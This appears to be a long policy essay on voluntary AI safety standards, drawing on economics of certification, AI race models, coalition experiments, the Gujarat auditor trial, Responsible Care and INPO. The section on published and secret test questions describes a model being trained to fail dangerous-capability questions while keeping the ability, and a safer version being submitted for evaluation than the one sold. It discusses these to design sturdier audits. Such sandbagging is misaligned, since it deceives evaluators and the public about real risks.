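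Lerner and Tirole find that sponsors of more attractive standards choose friendlier certifiers and concede less. A sponsor needs little outside endorsement if users already want its product, but needs a tougher certifier's approval if the product is doubtful. When few certifiers are available, a sponsor may have to concede more than it would like.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested this on real standards bodies in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. The bodies friendliest to sponsors asked for the fewest concessions, and better standards tended to go to friendlier bodies. So choosing a friendly body is not in itself evidence of a poor product.

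A popular chatbot may attract users because it is capable and cheap, so its developer could choose a lenient certifier and lose few customers. Neither quality makes the chatbot safe for third parties. Lerner and Tirole find little case for regulating the choice of certifier when a standard is mildly attractive, and conclude that partial regulation reduces welfare when the standard is attractive. But their analysis depends on persuading users, and many of the people at risk from a dangerous model will never use it.

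### When rivals gain from exchanging information

Publication doesn't always hurt the firm that publishes, and a separate line of research examines when competitors gain by sharing what they know about demand or costs. Kirby (1988) reports that several economists, including Esther Gal-Or, had shown that firms competing on quantity are never strictly better off sharing. Xavier Vives found that whether firms gain from sharing depends on whether they compete on quantity or price, and on whether their products are substitutes or complements.

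The reason lies in how a rival would use the information. Suppose a firm learns that demand will be strong. If firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a rival that also learned this would produce more and push the price down. If they compete on price, the rival would charge more, and some of its customers would switch to the first firm. Raith (1996) built a general model that includes virtually all earlier ones as special cases, and found that some simple principles explained results that had seemed inconclusive.

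None of these papers is about safety tests, but their reasoning applies to such tests reasonably well. A developer loses by publishing an elicitation technique that improves its rivals' products. It may gain by warning them that a common training method produces dangerous behaviour, because they would slow down or spend more on safeguards. Developers should therefore be more willing to share warnings than methods, but outsiders need the methods to judge whether to trust a reassuring score.

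The incentive to join also depends on who receives the information. The survey *Information sharing in oligopoly* distinguishes information shared with the whole market, a public good, from information shared exclusively between pairs of firms, a "club" good. An AI standard could circulate detailed results among members only. In the six-developer example with an exposure cost of 4, suppose each member's results are worth 1 to every other member. A developer that left a full group would lose information worth 5, so the club benefit needed to keep it would fall from 10 to 5. The public would see less, however, and would have to trust members to report one another's safety problems.

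### Knowing a rival's position in a race

Test results can also show developers who is ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the enmity between teams.

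The authors compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (e) and maximum capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

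A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the others are also weak. When everyone's capability is public, a strong leader also takes risks if its closest rival is just behind. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous in the first row, but it can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than capability, as in the second row.

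In the preceding model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck and models the competitors as states. It calls a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Publishing capabilities may lead competitors to relax if they discover that they are far apart, or to cut back on safety to win if they discover that they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. In the paper's main illustration, it begins to do so at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead equal to about a third of the range of capabilities wins roughly 95% of the time.

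Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with one historical case for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, which is too few cases to test it. One is the race to build long-range missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40, compared with the Soviet Union's 4. In the opposite case, the public launch of Sputnik revealed a close rival and set off the space race.

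They also find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each side then relies partly on the other's precautions. AI developers are in a similar position, since a company can release a harmful model without being in the lead.

These results seem to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, but competitors in the other two models choose their level of safety only once, so a team that sees a close rival can do little except cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time, so a firm that sees its rival racing can race in return, and the prospect of this deters both. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and new capabilities stay hidden for eight months, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth four months of development at full speed. Shortening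 the time that capabilities stay hidden makes a difference only at intermediate levels of danger. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that when monitoring is at or below a certain threshold, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who follows a company's internal research. The evaluator could probably ease the conflict between the models by confirming to rivals that a developer has stayed within an agreed limit, without revealing how close it came. Rivals would learn enough to enforce restraint but fairly little about who is ahead.

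### Published questions and secret ones

An open protocol can publish its questions or keep them secret. Publishing them lets any outsider with access to the model repeat the test and check the score, but it also lets the developer train on them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that such training becomes harder to rule out as more prompts and methods are made public. On most tests, training on the questions inflates the score. On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer would want a low score, and could train the model to fail those particular questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. Published questions may also help people who want to misuse a model.

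Secret questions avoid most of this, but the public then has to trust whoever holds them. Outsiders can't check whether the questions are hard enough, whether the grading is fair, or whether a favoured developer saw them in advance. The developer can also record the questions if the evaluator sends them to its computers, but handing over the model instead exposes the developer's most valuable asset. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from submitting a safer version of a model than the one it sells. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that this possibility may give developers a commercial reason to be vague about which version the evaluator is testing.

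*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends publishing aggregate results and giving affected organisations and authorised reviewers controlled access to the details. A test holder could also publish half the questions and keep the rest secret. If a model fails the published half of a biology test but does well on the secret half, somebody has probably trained it to fail the published questions. Each use of the secret questions risks exposing them, so the comparison works only once or a few times before the holder has to write new ones.

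Whether test questions are published or secret also affects the unravelling argument, which requires that a developer can prove its score. If the questions are published, others can easily reproduce the score, but it is less informative because the developer may have prepared for them. Keeping the questions secret makes the score more informative, but others must then trust the certifier's report of it, and the certifier may earn more by revealing little.

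## Experiments on joining, punishing and auditing

In the earlier models, three of six developers run safety tests while the other three free-ride, because the three members are still slightly better off. When economists put people in much the same position in laboratory experiments, the would-be members often refuse to join.

### Four players and an offer to bind themselves

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) had groups of four people play 20 rounds of a game. In each round, a player received 20 points and could keep them or put some into a common account. Each point in the account gave every player 0.4 points in one treatment and 0.65 in the other. A player therefore lost points by contributing, while the group as a whole gained.

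Before contributing, players said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to put in all 20 points. The volunteers were told how many had volunteered and then voted on whether to form the organisation, which required a unanimous vote. Members shared a cost of 2 points. Outsiders could keep their own points and still collect from the account.

Each treatment had 44 participants. They volunteered 83% of the time at the lower return and 76% at the higher one, but many of the organisations failed at the vote:

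| Return per point | Volunteers | Each member would earn | Each outsider could earn | Times this occurred | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 15 | 36 | 34 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 65 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | – | 114 | 69% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25 | 46 | 40 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 | 59 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | – | 99 | 91% |

If nobody contributes, everyone earns 20 points. Players who care only about their own points should therefore accept an organisation with three members at the lower return, and with as few as two at the higher one. Most groups of these sizes refused to form one. All four players belonged to 83% of the organisations that formed at the lower return and 68% of those that formed at the higher.

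Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of inequality. At the lower return, an outsider facing three members ends up with almost twice as much as each of them. If a player subtracts from its own payoff about half the average amount by which the other three are ahead, that is enough to make the three-member organisation not worth having.

Players also lost less by refusing than the theory implies. At the lower return, players without an organisation still contributed 4.2 points each on average and ended up with about 22.5 points, less than one point below what a member of a three-player organisation would have earned. At the higher return, the difference was about 5 points. Any volunteer could also veto the organisation, so if three volunteers vote independently and each accepts 61% of the time, it goes ahead only 23% of the time. Some players may also have refused in order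 to push the holdout into joining in a later round.

Three volunteers here could have gone ahead without the holdout, but they usually didn't. The threat behind an all-or-nothing rule, which Barrett dismissed as empty, may therefore be more credible than his model implies. However, carrying it out means losing a partial scheme that would have done some good.

The option of forming an organisation still helped overall. At the lower return, contributions averaged 10.6 points, compared with 5.0 in control groups that couldn't form one. At the higher return, they averaged 14.1 points with the option and 12.4 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. A failed attempt to form an organisation may also do harm, though the statistical evidence is weak. When no organisation formed at the higher return, players contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had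 the option.

### Voting on a minimum

In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) tested minimum-participation rules on groups of six, with payoffs close to those in the earlier six-developer example. Each player started a round with 10 points. A player who contributed gave up all 10, and each contribution gave every player 4.5 points. The group first voted on how many members an agreement needed, and the number with the most votes was adopted. Players then had a minute to decide whether to join and could see how many others had joined or refused. If too few joined, nobody contributed.

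In two of the four treatments, every contribution counted. When all six players joined, each earned 27 points instead of 10. Groups set the minimum membership at six in 72% of rounds, and most rounds ended with an agreement, usually one that included everybody.

In the other two treatments, contributions after the third added nothing. With three members, each member earned 13.5 and each outsider 23.5. With six members, everyone earned 13.5, so the three extra contributions wasted 30 points and left the original three no better off. Groups still set the minimum at six in 26% of rounds, compared with 49% for three. Agreements of six formed in 18% of rounds and agreements of three in 23%.

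When groups voted to adopt a minimum of three members, agreements of that size formed in only about half the rounds. Some players voted for the rule and then refused to join when the agreement depended on them, presumably because they had hoped to stay out while others joined. McEvoy also reports in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* that players often deliberately blocked profitable partial coalitions.

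In one treatment of each pair, half the players received 5 points per contribution and the other half received 4. This inequality made little difference to the minimum that groups adopted, which is mildly encouraging for an industry of unequal companies. But each treatment had only three groups, so the percentages are rough.

The software also enforced the minimum. Once one player had caused an agreement of six to fail, the other five couldn't carry on without that player, whereas five AI developers could. The experiment therefore shows that people will choose an all-or-nothing rule when everyone's contribution matters, but not whether they would stick to it. The four-player game is better evidence on that point.

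Both experiments made members contribute automatically. Kosfeld and colleagues ran an extra treatment in which members could hold back points and pay a penalty, and found similar results, although players learned more slowly. In an experiment by McEvoy (2008), by contrast, contributions fell when members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. This was partly because an agreement needed more members to be worthwhile and partly because many cheated. Requiring everyone to join raised contributions again.

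### Moving to a group that punishes

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let 84 participants, in populations of 12, choose between a group whose members could punish one another and a group without sanctions. Many avoided the punishing group at first. But according to the paper's abstract, which Giberson reports in *Punish or Perish?*, the whole population eventually moved there and cooperated strongly.

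The migration result looks much more encouraging for voluntary standards than the refusals in the other experiments, but it applies less as more of a standard's benefit goes to outsiders. Kosfeld and colleagues point out that players in experiments of this kind can't free-ride on other people's decision to join. Someone who stayed in the group without sanctions got nothing from contributions in the group with sanctions, whereas a developer outside an AI standard would still benefit from its rivals' tests.

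The participants in these experiments also played for modest sums, about €24 each in the four-player game, and had no shareholders. A company's board might accept an unequal but profitable arrangement that an annoyed player would reject. But it might also reject one for fear of falling behind in a race. The games leave out that risk, since the points an outsider saved didn't make that player a stronger competitor in the next round.

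### Who chooses the auditor: a trial in Gujarat

In the laboratory games, a computer recorded every contribution, but a safety standard has to rely on auditors, who may be paid by the companies they examine. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, that tested whether changing that arrangement would produce more honest reports.

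Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, a plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors that filed false reports.

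Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with several changes:

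- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks earned more, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

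The researchers also sent the colleges to re-check a sample of plants that had kept the ordinary system, to measure how honest its auditors were. For particulates, a type of air pollution, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% exceeded it when re-checked. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

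The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the reduction depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

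The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the regulator rarely threatened closure or cut off the power. When they found readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases. An honest report therefore put an extreme polluter at far greater risk of these penalties than a marginal one.

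The trial introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the measurements. If re-checks were the only change and plants chose whom to hire, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else may have caused part of the jump.

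### Applying the Gujarat system to AI

Of these experiments, the Gujarat trial offers the most practical lesson for AI. A developer that picks and pays its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest as a plant that hires its own auditor, and Gujarat's written rules did little to contain that conflict. A standards body could instead collect a fee from every developer, choose the evaluator itself and send a second evaluator to repeat some of the tests. Developers would still fund the audits, so this is compatible with the earlier argument that a missing certificate reveals more when sellers pay.

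The numbers would have to change, however. In Gujarat, between 34 and 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants, so random assignment made a plant's auditor hard to predict. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, and a random draw between two of them would leave a developer with little uncertainty about its auditor. Re-checking 20% of audits would also make little sense with six developers, since most would go a year without a re-check. The standards body could re-check them all. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments longer than a year may work better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as seems likely when an audit covers a developer's internal documents.

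A more serious problem is deciding what counts as an accurate result. Two people who measure particulates in the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, and the legal limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. A dangerous capability is much less well defined. If a second evaluator gets a higher score on a biology test, the first may have been lenient, or the second may have been better at elicitation. A bonus for matching the re-check could make things worse, because two evaluators who both did the minimum would agree. Paying extra for finding capabilities that the other evaluator missed would avoid this but would tempt evaluators to exaggerate.

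Re-checks would work best on questions with a definite answer, such as whether the developer ran the required number of attempts or tested the version it later sold. An evaluator could check which version was sold by buying access to the released model as an ordinary customer, without telling the developer. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could clean up for the day, but they didn't know when a re-check would happen.

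Gujarat also had a regulator that could shut a plant down, whereas a voluntary standards body can do little more than withdraw a certificate. And because the plants couldn't lawfully avoid an audit by leaving the scheme, the trial provides no evidence on whether honest auditors would drive members out of a voluntary one. Even with a legal duty, about 30% of the plants filed no report in a typical year, some because they claimed the rule didn't apply to them, and the new system did not significantly change that share.

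## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in chemicals and manufacturing

Unlike the plants in the Gujarat trial, American chemical companies could choose whether to join Responsible Care, a programme that the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council) launched in 1989. A federal register recorded the toxic emissions of both members and non-members, and researchers have used it to study which companies joined and whether they then became cleaner.

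### Codes without checks

The industry started the programme to repair its reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, a decade that included the Bhopal disaster. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*).

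The association's members, about 180 companies, made most of the industry's output, and all of them had to adopt the programme. The programme had ten principles and six codes on subjects such as pollution prevention, process safety and relations with neighbours. The codes listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" either by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. An AI standard written this way would require a developer to have a testing policy but would not specify what the tests should find.

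Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first only a consultant saw how individual members were doing. The association could revoke a company's membership, but one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

### Who joined

Since 1987, American law has required factories that handle more than a certain amount of a listed toxic chemical to report their emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities.

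King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much each facility would normally emit that year, given its number of employees and line of business. A facility's score was the difference between that estimate and its actual emissions, so a large plant making a dirty product got a bad score only if it emitted more than similar plants. A firm's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by size. King and Lenox separately measured how dirty the firm's lines of business were.

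The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that stayed out. The idea of a shared reputation predicts this, since these firms had the most to lose from a scandal. Lenox adds that the free-riders outside the programme tended to be small or to make few chemicals, and suspects that people outside the industry didn't much mind their absence.

Members were dirtier partly because they worked in dirtier lines of business. Membership had a correlation of 0.27 with how dirty a firm's line of business was, but only 0.08 with being dirtier than comparable firms. Much of the apparent adverse selection therefore arose because firms in hazardous businesses tended to join. That needn't be a fault, because an AI standard that attracted the developers of the most dangerous models would have the right members, provided it changed what they did.

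King and Lenox found no sign that the membership got worse over time. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 resembled existing members, and clean firms were not leaving to avoid being associated with dirtier ones.

### Whether members relaxed after joining

From 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members of similar size, visibility and initial dirtiness. The gap was 0.045 points a year, on a scale where the standard deviation among firms was 0.8. To remove permanent differences between firms that no database records, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. This estimate depends on the few firms that changed status. The gap still favoured non-members but was no longer statistically significant, and King and Lenox call the evidence for slower improvement weak. They are more confident that members did not improve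 faster.

These results could have arisen because dirtier firms joined or because firms relaxed once membership protected them from criticism. The data support the first explanation much better, but another comparison in the paper bears on the second. Before 1990, association members and other firms cut their total emissions at about the same rate. After the programme began, non-members' annual reductions grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by about 2. This gap remains statistically significant when King and Lenox allow for permanent differences between firms.

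So members continued at much the same pace while everyone else sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned campaigners' attention to the firms outside it. It's also possible that members would have sped up too if the programme hadn't sheltered them. The emissions figures fit both explanations, but the programme did harm only if the second is right.

If members reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, the register would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox's analysis explains less than 7% of the variation in firms' yearly improvement, partly because emissions tend to fall in jumps when a plant installs new equipment.

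### Allowing for who joins

Comparing members with non-members can understate or overstate a programme's effect. If firms join because they find pollution hard to cut and want help, members may lag behind non-members even when the programme helps them. If the firms that join were going to cut pollution anyway, the programme looks more effective than it is.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, address this by using conditions at a company's other plants. Political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey may make Dow more likely to join the programme, and joining brings in all of its plants. But that pressure does not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Conditions in New Jersey can therefore help predict whether the Louisiana plant is in the programme, but they don't depend on how hard it is to cut pollution there. Economists call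 such a predictor an instrumental variable. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't make it much cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger check this assumption statistically, but it is a strong one, since a well-run company would probably share such knowledge among its plants.

The sample covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to comparable plants. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7–9%, enough to offset about a year of the average plant's reductions. In the final estimates, which use a larger sample, the increase was about 15%.

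Simple averages give the opposite impression. Between 1990 and 2000, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% for non-members. But suppose dirty plants cut their pollution by 12% a year and clean ones by 3%, whether or not they belong to the programme. If most members' plants are dirty and most non-members' plants are clean, members will improve faster even though the programme does nothing, and a trade association could publish such averages in good faith.

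Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Estimates for the same period suggest that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. One plausible reason is that an explosion at a company's plant does much of its harm to the company itself, while emissions mostly harm other people. For an AI developer, a model deleting a customer's files is like the explosion, while a stranger using the model to make a weapon is more like the emissions.

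Emissions also don't measure some of the practices in the codes. Nash describes a study based on interviews at 16 mid-sized firms. Some said the programme had changed little except their paperwork, but almost all had increased their employees' involvement with local communities, and all had begun to demand more of the distributors that handled their chemicals.

King later took a more favourable view of the programme. Writing for Tuck School of Business, he reports research that found members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. He also reports that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears. The rise in share prices fits the programme's original purpose, but it does not show that plants became safer. As King and Lenox had pointed out, a trade association can protect its members by changing public opinion without solving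 the problem that worried people.

### An association that expelled members

Nash compares Responsible Care with trade association programmes for textile makers, forestry companies and chemical distributors. Only the National Association of Chemical Distributors made outside verification compulsory. Under Responsible Care and the forestry programme, companies could choose whether to let outsiders verify their management systems. The textile programme had no verification, and only about a third of the association's members took part.

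The distributors' association also enforced its rule. In 1995 it required members to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and it ended the membership of three companies that refused. In 1998 its members voted for on-site audits, and nine more companies lost their membership for refusing them. These cases show that an association can make audits a real condition of membership, but not what this one would have done with a large member that accepted an audit and failed it. By April 2000 the auditors had completed more than 120 audits and told only three companies to correct their systems and pay for another audit.

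The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check on the companies that distributed their products, so a distributor might face a different audit from each supplier. A single audit that all its suppliers accepted would save it trouble. AI developers might welcome a thorough audit for the same reason, if it replaced separate examinations by each bank and ministry that bought their models.

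Eighteen manufacturers also paid for closer inspections of distributors. The ordinary audit checked, for example, that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading dangerous chemicals, while the closer inspection looked at how its workers unloaded the trucks. Because the manufacturers relied on the distributors to handle their products safely, they had a reason to want an honest report, unlike a company that hires its own auditor.

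Nash had no data on whether the distributors became safer. Strict rules may also drive the worst firms out of an association, which raises the average safety of its members without making any firm safer. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, an early study of Responsible Care, argues that most firms' voluntary compliance may depend on forcing the free-riding minority to follow the code. King and Lenox similarly conclude that a scheme may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", and contrast Responsible Care with nuclear power, where a government regulator backed the industry's own inspectors.

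### What certification changed

Responsible Care eventually adopted the outside checks its critics had wanted. From 2005 it required certification, and every member had to complete an audit by an independent, accredited firm by the end of 2007. Members then had to renew their certificates every three years.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) uses data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to measure the effect of certification on emissions. It compares the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, so that anything affecting the whole industry, such as a recession, cancels out. It finds no statistically significant effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018)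 applies the same method to accidents at 1,136 facilities and also finds no significant effect. Certification could still have an effect too small or too uneven for these methods to detect, particularly on accidents, which are rare.

The new rule's design may explain the disappointing result. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado note in a 2013 draft of the emissions paper that the certificate required a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but did not require any particular level of emissions. An AI developer could likewise earn a certificate for its risk-management process while releasing a model that fails every test for dangerous abilities.

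By 2002, government rules also covered 75% of the activities that Responsible Care had originally required, up from 13% in 1988. Auditors may therefore have been checking that companies did what the law already required. If so, a certification requirement introduced in 1989 might have achieved more.

### Why ISO 14001 looks better

Studies of ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard, report better results from certification. Potoski and Prakash found that it improved compliance with the law. Vidovic and colleagues' draft describes Potoski and Prakash's 2005 study of emissions and a 2006 study by Michael Toffel as the two most systematic comparisons of certified and uncertified facilities over time. Both found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more, even though the standard doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

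Other results are less consistent. King and colleagues found in 2005 that certification had, if anything, a slightly negative effect on improvement. Michael Russo found in 2009 that facilities that adopted the standard early had lower emissions, and that emissions fell further the longer a facility had been certified. Some earlier studies were more favourable, but Vidovic and colleagues give good reasons to discount them. Those studies relied on questionnaires, and the people answering were probably the managers who had decided to seek certification.

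ISO 14001 did well in the most systematic studies, while certification under Responsible Care made no measurable difference. This is odd because Responsible Care certification was modelled on ISO 14001. Both use independent auditors, and neither sets a limit on emissions. The most likely explanation is that different kinds of companies were audited. A facility usually seeks an ISO 14001 certificate because its managers or customers want one. In 1999, for example, Ford and General Motors announced that their main suppliers would have to get it. Responsible Care imposed certification on all existing members at once, including companies that might never have asked for it.

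The favourable ISO 14001 results may partly reflect which companies seek certification, rather than what certification does. Researchers can match certified facilities with others by size, industry and past emissions, but not by how determined their managers were to cut pollution. The Responsible Care studies are less exposed to this problem because the date of the new rule didn't depend on any one company's plans. Similarly, good behaviour by the first AI developers to accept audits would be weak evidence that audits improve behaviour. Developers that accept audits later, and only because a customer or an association insists, would provide a better test.

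### Why nobody could repeat these studies for AI

All of this research depends on the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox note that they studied one of the most measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

The US Toxics Release Inventory covers companies whether or not they have joined a voluntary programme. It began two years before Responsible Care, so researchers could see how future members had behaved before joining. It also counts pounds of named chemicals, a measure that is the same at every plant. No comparable public register exists for AI models, and their test scores are harder to compare because they depend on how evaluators elicit the models' capabilities.

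Even a good register would cover only a handful of frontier developers. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, but too few changed status to settle whether membership slowed improvement. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in other concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join a programme at about the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Outcomes are also harder to measure for AI than for chemical plants, which emit something every day, because the most important AI harms may never have happened.

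An independent laboratory could build a rough substitute by buying ordinary access to every developer's released models and running the same tests on them each year. It would have to begin before a standard took effect and include developers that refused to join. It would also have to retest old models as elicitation improved, because otherwise a rise in scores might only mean that the testers had become more skilful. The laboratory would still learn nothing about models that developers use only internally.

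## Case studies of nuclear power, aviation, brokerage and computing benchmarks

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with nuclear power, where companies inspect one another's plants. Airlines, stockbrokers and makers of AI chips also submit to common checks or pool information with their competitors. These cases can't provide an average effect of the kind sought in the chemical studies, but they show in some detail why firms stayed in a scheme and how their confidential information was handled.

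### Nuclear power

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since, and it now has 22 members, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO wrote the part of that report about itself.

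INPO visits each plant about every two years. For a full review, 18 to 25 experts watch operators deal with simulated emergencies and compare the plant with standards that often go beyond federal rules. Smaller teams make the visits between full reviews. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive. Many of the inspectors work for other utilities. In 2025 INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments, in addition to its staff of about 375.

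A utility that refused to take part in INPO would probably have trouble with its insurer. INPO's evaluations affect members' premiums, and its reports go to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement electricity. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, claims that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. He adds that under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, American plants in effect insure one another.

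INPO also relies on embarrassment among peers. Chief executives have to attend a meeting about the plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. If a member still won't fix a serious problem, INPO can approach the member's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership.

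Following INPO's advice can also save a utility money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, puts the cost of recovering from a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO's budget is about $110 million a year, mostly from dues, so the average member pays at most about $5 million a year. Avoiding one shutdown every two years would cover that. By contrast, an AI developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model may greatly benefit the public, but the immediate result for the developer is a delayed product.

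INPO keeps its findings private, bars members from passing its reports to outsiders, and expects them not to use the information for competitive advantage. INPO told GAO that publicity would make plant staff less candid and encourage utilities to aim for the legal minimum. But this secrecy can keep safety warnings from the public. About 12 times in two years, the NRC decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. GAO recommended that the NRC issue such notices anyway.

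The public still had some information, because utilities also had to report many events directly to the NRC, which made the reports public. The secrecy mainly covered INPO's own analysis and scores. Confidential ratings of AI developers would likewise be easier to defend if a law separately required developers to report serious incidents publicly.

INPO keeps information about plants confidential, but if it learns that a plant is breaking federal rules and the utility doesn't report this, it must make sure the NRC finds out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a case in which INPO got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by leaking damning information to the NRC. An AI standards body could not threaten companies this way without a regulator behind it.

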